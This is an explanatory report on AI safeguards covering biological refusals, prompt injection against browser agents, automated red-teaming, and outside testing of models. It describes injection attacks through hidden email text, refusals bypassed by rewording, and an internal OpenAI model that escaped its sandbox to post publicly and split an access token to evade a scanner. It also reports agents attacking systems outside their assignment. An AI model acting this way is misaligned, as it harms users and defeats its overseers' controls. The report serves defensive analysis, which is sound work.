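The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 evidently have some refusal training, since they refused 86.6% and 66.1%, respectively, of the prompts in Meta's test on chemical weapons. They refused questions about biology less often, as the table above shows. Users can also remove such training by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. Meta did not test for this with Muse Spark because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. Open-weight developers can't assume that, but they can try to keep dangerous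 material out of the training data, or test before release how dangerous the model becomes after hostile fine-tuning.

In tests described in Meta's report, an open-weight model that anyone could download did about as well as a version of Muse Spark with most of its safety training removed, which Meta considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. With the consulting firm Faculty, Meta wrote 44 tasks based on steps that usually stop people from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. It counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points. The Muse Spark version reached that level on 30 tasks, and the best of three unnamed open-weight models reached it on 29. All the models refused some tasks at first, but Meta got past most of the refusals by changing the instructions. The scores are uncertain because experts disagreed about the grading and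 the best open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applied to biology, a safeguard on a closed model would delay wide access to a given level of help by about four months. The delay would be useful, especially if governments and laboratories used it to prepare, and the most capable models would always have safeguards. But a closed developer pays for its classifiers, while the people it turns away can soon use an open model instead.

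### How much the models help

The best evidence on how much models help beginners comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and each was given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

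The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The models' suggestions for DNA sequences and materials were often wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with models got further through the individual steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times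 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial. In Anthropic's own test, people using it had scored 2.53 times as high on a written weapons plan as people without it. That test and the trial measured different things, but the gap between their results suggests that writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. In OpenAI's quizzes on two biological threats, ChatGPT agent gave little help even on paper, though its safeguards were on. Average scores were 51% and 37% with it, compared with 45% and 38% without it. The companies therefore probably took their 2025 precautions before their models could help most beginners very much.

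The trial tested only beginners using models from mid-2025. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its much newer Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. This is a company's assessment of its own product, not a public trial. It does not contradict Hong and colleagues' findings, because a well-funded group can hire people with the practical skills that the trial's participants lacked.

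OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards, like Anthropic's, work best against people who need many answers. A team with its own scientists would be harder to stop because it may need help with only one or two difficult steps.

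## Safeguards on agent products

Safeguards on agents mostly protect users from outsiders, whereas biological safeguards protect the public from users. An agent is a model that can act as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes one that can check a calendar, buy the ingredients for a meal and work on websites after the user logs in. A dishonest web page can cause a chatbot to give the user a wrong answer, but if it misdirects an agent, the user may lose money or private documents.

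The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads.

### How an injection works

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like an inquiry from a supplier but contains instructions, in white text that the user cannot see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

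The model receives the user's request and the contents of the inbox as text, and has to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. If it treats the hidden text as an instruction, it forwards the emails and then drafts the replies as usual. The user sees the drafts and has no reason to suspect anything.

Companies have found similar failures in their own tests. A fake email about "mailbox hygiene" got an early version of Anthropic's browser agent to delete a user's emails without asking. In an OpenAI test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

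An attack through hidden instructions requires text that the agent will read and a harmful action that it can take. Companies can therefore train the model to ignore such instructions, or limit what the agent can do if it follows them. The products described here use both safeguards.

### Asking the user first

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In the company's tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. On sensitive sites, such as banking or email, the agent also switched to Watch Mode, which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. But the agent could sometimes continue if the user did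 not answer a question, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an MIT index of AI agents.

Anthropic began more cautiously. In August 2025 it offered a browser extension to 1,000 subscribers, according to its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content, though customers would probably have liked to hand over some financial tasks.

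The preview stayed small for about three months. Anthropic opened it to everyone on its Max plan in November and to all paying subscribers on 18 December, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Anthropic announced the general release on its blog on 26 August 2026, a year after the pilot.

Google's agent in the Chrome browser, called auto browse, may ask the user to take over to finalize a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It must also get the user's confirmation before opening certain banking and medical sites. A fixed list of sites triggers this check, so a hidden instruction cannot make the model skip it. Confirmations that depend on the model's training are easier to subvert.

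All these measures rely on the user paying attention. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison wrote that its main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent at all times. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls monitoring the most important protection. It also makes users responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases, a step that a careless company could take just as easily.

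### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Sandboxing confines a program to a restricted space to limit the damage it can do outside. At launch, the code that ChatGPT agent ran could contact the internet only to download images and certain datasets. Even a request for a web page can leak information, because an attacker can get the agent to put a password into the address it requests. Chrome therefore lets its agent visit an address the model has written only if it is already publicly known.

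OpenAI turned off memory for its ChatGPT agent so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal what the service remembered about the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) states that the Atlas agent could not download files, install extensions or open other applications, and that users could run it logged out of their accounts. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) adds that users could control logins site by site, and that OpenAI warned them that attacks might still succeed.

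Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the most detailed design. The browser keeps a list of sites relevant to each task. The agent may only read on some of these sites, but may also click and type on others. An agent asked to buy the ingredients for a recipe can read the recipe site and fill a basket at the grocer's, but a hidden instruction in the recipe cannot send it to the user's email. The list gives less protection when the task involves email, because the agent then needs access to the inbox.

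A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Google first shipped a simpler site list without the separate read-only group. The company pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of these boundaries. Parker gives no attack success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the design works.

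### Detectors and attack success rates

Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI or Google on how often injections succeed. Those in the table are all its own.

| Test | Model | Success without the added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025: four types of attack specific to browsers | Claude in the pilot | 35.7% | 0% |
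| November 2025: automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026: stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5, with November's safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| The same attacks | Opus 5, with the newest safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

Willison called the 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted it was a good idea to release such agents without completely reliable protection. Anthropic ran the pilot tests in a mode where Claude rarely asked for permission, so users who approved actions themselves had some further protection.

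Anthropic's detectors scan what the agent reads for prompt injections before it acts. By August 2026 these detectors were probes, like those in the company's biological classifiers. When a probe finds a likely injection, it warns Claude to be suspicious. A separate classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

The results show that such defences quickly lose their effect. The safeguards that had halved the success rate in August 2025 barely helped against November's attacker, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attacks without them and 7.6% with them. New safeguards cut this to 1.4%, but they did almost nothing against the attacks of August 2026. Anthropic had changed the model's settings and the grading by then, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, the newest score of 0% probably won't last. Anthropic's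 *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that injection "remains a moving target" and reports that 0.3% of attacks still got through to Fable 5. Even without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted the same attacks far better than Opus 4.5, so the improvement in the models themselves looks more durable.

A real attacker can also keep trying. VentureBeat, citing a February 2026 Anthropic system card, reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Safeguards that fail more than half the time against a persistent attacker are not enough for an agent that works without supervision.

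OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model without the product's other safeguards. The model resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data and pass it on. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had resisted 75% of the latter attacks when it ran on the o3 model. OpenAI was evidently relying on the other safeguards to stop attacks that the model did not resist.

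### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

Finding new prompt injections by hand is slow, so OpenAI trained models to find them. The model that found the resignation-letter attack tested an injection on a simulated Atlas agent and revised it using the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company then retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

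The strongest of these attackers is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. It trained against a group of defending models and earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure. The defenders earned a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have scored well by refusing to do anything.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the model of that name with human red-teamers on a copy of a published injection test. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI produced these figures itself and does not say how many scenarios there were or how much time each side had. In November 2025, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's result suggests that this has changed, although part of the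 gap could also be explained by GPT-Red having more attempts.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which it says fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It tested the model in situations held back from training, but the attacks came from the same system that had helped to train it, so people using different attacks might succeed more often. For one family of attacks discovered by an earlier version of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports only that the success rate is "below 10%".

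The 0.05% figure is also weak evidence about browser agents, because it covers direct injections, which reach the model through the conversation itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found higher success rates in the GPT-5.6 system card for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. OpenAI's announcement reports scores of over 97% on several such tests. A score of 97% would mean a 3% failure rate, which is 60 times the 0.05% figure.

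OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. The company does not state the amount, but it gave up computing power that it could have used to make its products more capable.

### A model withdrawn from internal use

An agent can also ignore its instructions when nobody is attacking it. In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the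 submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting an access token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable.

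OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company changed before bringing the model back. The company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue.

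When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' systems. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. That command did no harm only because it timed out, so "low severity" seems a lenient rating for it.

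OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That same month, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped using a powerful research tool for a time, but it has not published the length of the pause or the monitor's detection rate. Outsiders learned of the pause only after it ended. They have to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of this, although that account includes failures that reflect badly on the company.

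### Whether the safeguards pay for themselves

Agent safeguards have a commercial advantage over biological safeguards because they often protect the customers who pay for the product. Suppose a business has 1,000 employees who each give an agent five tasks a day, 250 days a year, and one task in 10,000 encounters a prompt injection. That makes 125 attacks a year. About 14 would succeed at an 11.2% success rate, about two at 1.4%, and one every two or three years at 0.3%. Few businesses would buy a product with the 11.2% rate if a rival sold one with the 0.3% rate.

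Some companies use security as a selling point. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents Chrome's controls on agents to business customers and promotes a paid version that blocks transfers of sensitive data. VentureBeat says security managers can use Anthropic's attack rates when deciding what to buy, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card did not break its rates down by type of agent. Two days after OpenAI announced GPT-Red, Schmidt and Xu (2026) of the consultancy Gartner predicted in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* that vendors with strong automated red-teaming "will earn trust".

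Competition rewards these safeguards, which is good for safety. But they are weak evidence that a company is careful, since a company that cared only about revenue would want them too. Publishing failures is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic disclosed the 11.2% figure and drew criticism from Willison, while a less candid company could have announced new defences and left out the number.

The incentive is weaker for private users, who may never discover that an agent leaked their data. It is weaker still when the harm falls on a third party, because a customer who wants a task done may not mind if the agent breaks into another company's system to do it.

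### Fewer confirmations and wider access

In August 2026, Anthropic relaxed its most visible safeguard, which was that Claude in Chrome usually asked users to approve its actions. Working without approval had been experimental during the pilot. Actions that a classifier rates as safe are now approved automatically, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says users will be interrupted less, but Claude will still ask before making purchases, sharing personal data or taking certain other costly or irreversible actions.

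The change may not have made the product less safe. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions are likely to stop reading the requests, while the classifier checks every action. Anthropic also made the change after its measured attack rates had fallen. But users can judge a confirmation request themselves, and they have to rely on Anthropic's tests to judge the classifier.

OpenAI wrote from the start that it "may revisit" some of ChatGPT agent's limits, namely Watch Mode, the network restrictions and the decision to disable memory. Confirmations lasted at least until the following spring, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included a section on them.

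According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), the company made the Atlas agent more persistent in February 2026 by reducing its "laziness" on repetitive work, such as going through hundreds of emails. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned users against broad requests to review their emails and take whatever action was needed, because these make prompt injections easier. An agent that reads more emails also gives attackers more chances to reach it.

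In May 2026, Atlas had 20.3% of measured web traffic from agents, compared with about 47% for the rival browser Comet, according to PPC Land. OpenAI decided to retire Atlas in August and move its agent features into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) lists better support for downloads and logins among the improvements. Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) announced that the ChatGPT desktop app could read and send messages through Apple's Messages app.

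At launch, the Atlas agent could not download files or open other applications. According to OpenAI's own measurements, its models had since become more resistant to prompt injection, so some of the wider access granted since launch may be justified. But those measurements cover how well a model resists an attack, while the old limits protected users when the model failed to resist one.

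## Government and outside testing before release

Most published figures on agent safeguards come from the companies that sell the agents. Governments and independent researchers can provide a second opinion, which is most useful while the company still has time to act on it.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time. These are now called UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

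### The American agreements

The American institute, now called CAISI, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency CAISI belongs to. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement doesn't name the models or give the number of evaluations that led a company to change something.

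MeriTalk reports that the American government's CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Their stated aims now include helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition", alongside sharing information and improving products.

The testing continued after a change of president, so it evidently has some support from both parties and from the companies. But a testing body that takes orders from a cabinet secretary will probably focus most on the dangers that worry the government in office, and a later government could change its orders again.

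### How a test runs

A company first decides which version of the model to hand over. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received both early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the company may still change the model, so tests of the final candidate are a better guide to what customers will get. Those later tests leave little time to fix anything.

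The company must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because if a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. Testers also need the protected version to find out whether the safeguards work.

CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government may take part. Testers can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's own staff may not have, but outsiders cannot check some of the work. The company and the government see the detailed findings, while the public usually gets a summary, often in the company's system card.

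After testing, the company decides what to do. No agreement with public terms lets CAISI or UK AISI stop a release, and NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". A company could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report, although it would have to explain that decision if the harm occurred.

Private organisations test models in much the same way. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The testers could use their own methods, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

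### Weaknesses found in ChatGPT agent and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes in September 2025. CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but CAISI showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with a hijack of the agent. The attacker could then have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

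UK AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, including the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with internal documents about how they worked. The testers found prompt injections and disguised requests that the classifiers missed. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that method. The company published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the redesign made the product.

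These are probably the best examples of government testing improving a product. CAISI found a way past defences that OpenAI's engineers had considered adequate, and the company fixed it quickly. But both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise weaknesses they had already repaired. The repairs were also a small burden compared with delaying a release. A finding that took six months to fix would be a much harder test of whether a company acts on what testers find.

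### UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

Besides testing safeguards, UK AISI measures what models can do. It had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview try to take over a simulated company network completely, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the task, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

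The apparent doubling in a month is weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. It matters more that a model finished the task at all, since no earlier one had. However, the simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended company's network.

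Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its April test result, and the test does not appear to have caused those limits. It did give outsiders independent evidence that the model was dangerous enough to justify them.

UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The institute used a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, reaching them through software or services they depended on. The Next Web reported this rate, and a rate of 6.3% for the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

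Astra therefore overstepped its assignment more than four times as often as the older model. The rate should be lower in the product customers use, because OpenAI runs it with the classifiers on and restricts its cyber abilities. But the result matches an incident inside OpenAI that summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it suggests that newer models may be overstepping their assignments more often.

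UK AISI published the finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier.

### Less time for testers

Testing periods became shorter as competition grew. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

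METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more work would probably have drawn better performance from the models, so its results may have understated their abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

A rough calculation shows how much time can matter. One participant in Anthropic's bounty programme needed about 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose that testers find such weaknesses at random, at an average rate of one per 100 hours. The chance of finding at least one in *t* hours is

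1 − e^(−*t*/100)

That gives 33% for 40 hours of work and 98% for 400 hours. A company could make up for a shorter deadline by hiring ten testers instead of one, but only for work that can be done in parallel. Each of the ten would also need time to learn from scratch how the new model behaves.

Companies released some models before the government had tested them. Time reported in August 2025 that Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March, although Google had signed the Seoul commitments. Testing after release can still lead to fixes, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model can already use it.

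The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five companies had access agreements in May 2026. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers were not among them. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but only after the weights are released.

A thorough test of a finished model can still miss some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers,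 argues that a final test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

To remedy this, Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Apollo hoped to do such work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument does not depend on who does the work.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Amodei and Altman promised this in September 2026. Anthropic had already done something similar in 2025, when it gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with important employees for a review of a pilot risk report.

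In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more flexible, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that design details could leak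 to rivals because evaluators may work for several companies, but it intends to share those details when the stakes are high enough.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and could presumably decline to renew their access.

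Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. METR is on the highest, and other evaluators get less access. Those on the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

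### What METR could publish

A separate METR project shows how such access can work. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed much of the change to help from AI.

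METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, finding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have had little basis for either criticism.

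Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list important evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the second would justify hiding almost anything about how an AI company works.

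Anthropic published, through METR, a finding that its own report was too reassuring, in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public. This is better evidence of care than an announcement about evaluators. But the financial risk was limited, because investors may welcome the news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Publishing a report of a serious safety failure would be stronger evidence of care.

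METR relies on donations and takes no payment for these assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and it needs their continued cooperation. McCandlish stressed that the project began well before the September pledge and was not part of it, so the project's results don't show what the six embedded staff will be able to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its part as four months of work by six people. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week project due to start in early December and states that its access is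 "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
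| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

METR's assessment at OpenAI covers possible misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work resembles technical help more than an audit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

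The limit on what Transluce can make public matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but not the public. However, OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, and Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

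Critics argue that Altman has not kept his pledge. Evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, considers such conversations important because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

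Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' descriptions of their terms support much of the criticism. However, the pilots go further than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which two METR employees and Greenblatt had six days on site. The three had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or overconfident, according to Greenblatt.

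In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why the company was negotiating with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Because the dismissals reportedly concerned sharing information with outside safety researchers, Mowshowitz worries that remaining staff will be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

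He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them and the evaluators are credible. OpenAI had another reason to act, since it had signed a White House accord that September promising independent assessments. It cites the accord in its announcement. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a broader follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, though the details are not final. None of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework.

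## System cards and what they disclose

Outside testers' findings usually reach the public through a system card, a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The company writes the card and has a say in what the testers contribute. For example, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026 (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary for the card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. A system card is therefore mostly a company's account of its own product, and it is most useful when it includes results the company would prefer not to publish.

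### How much longer the cards have become

Anthropic's system cards have quickly grown longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for Opus 4.7 had 232 pages, according to kingjinsight, a personal blog.

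| Model | Release | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 (assessment only) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A little over 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a web page, has 56 figures and 18 tables before its section on safeguards. Google has published less. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google mentioned tests without giving the results. He found that Anthropic did the same in several places in its card.

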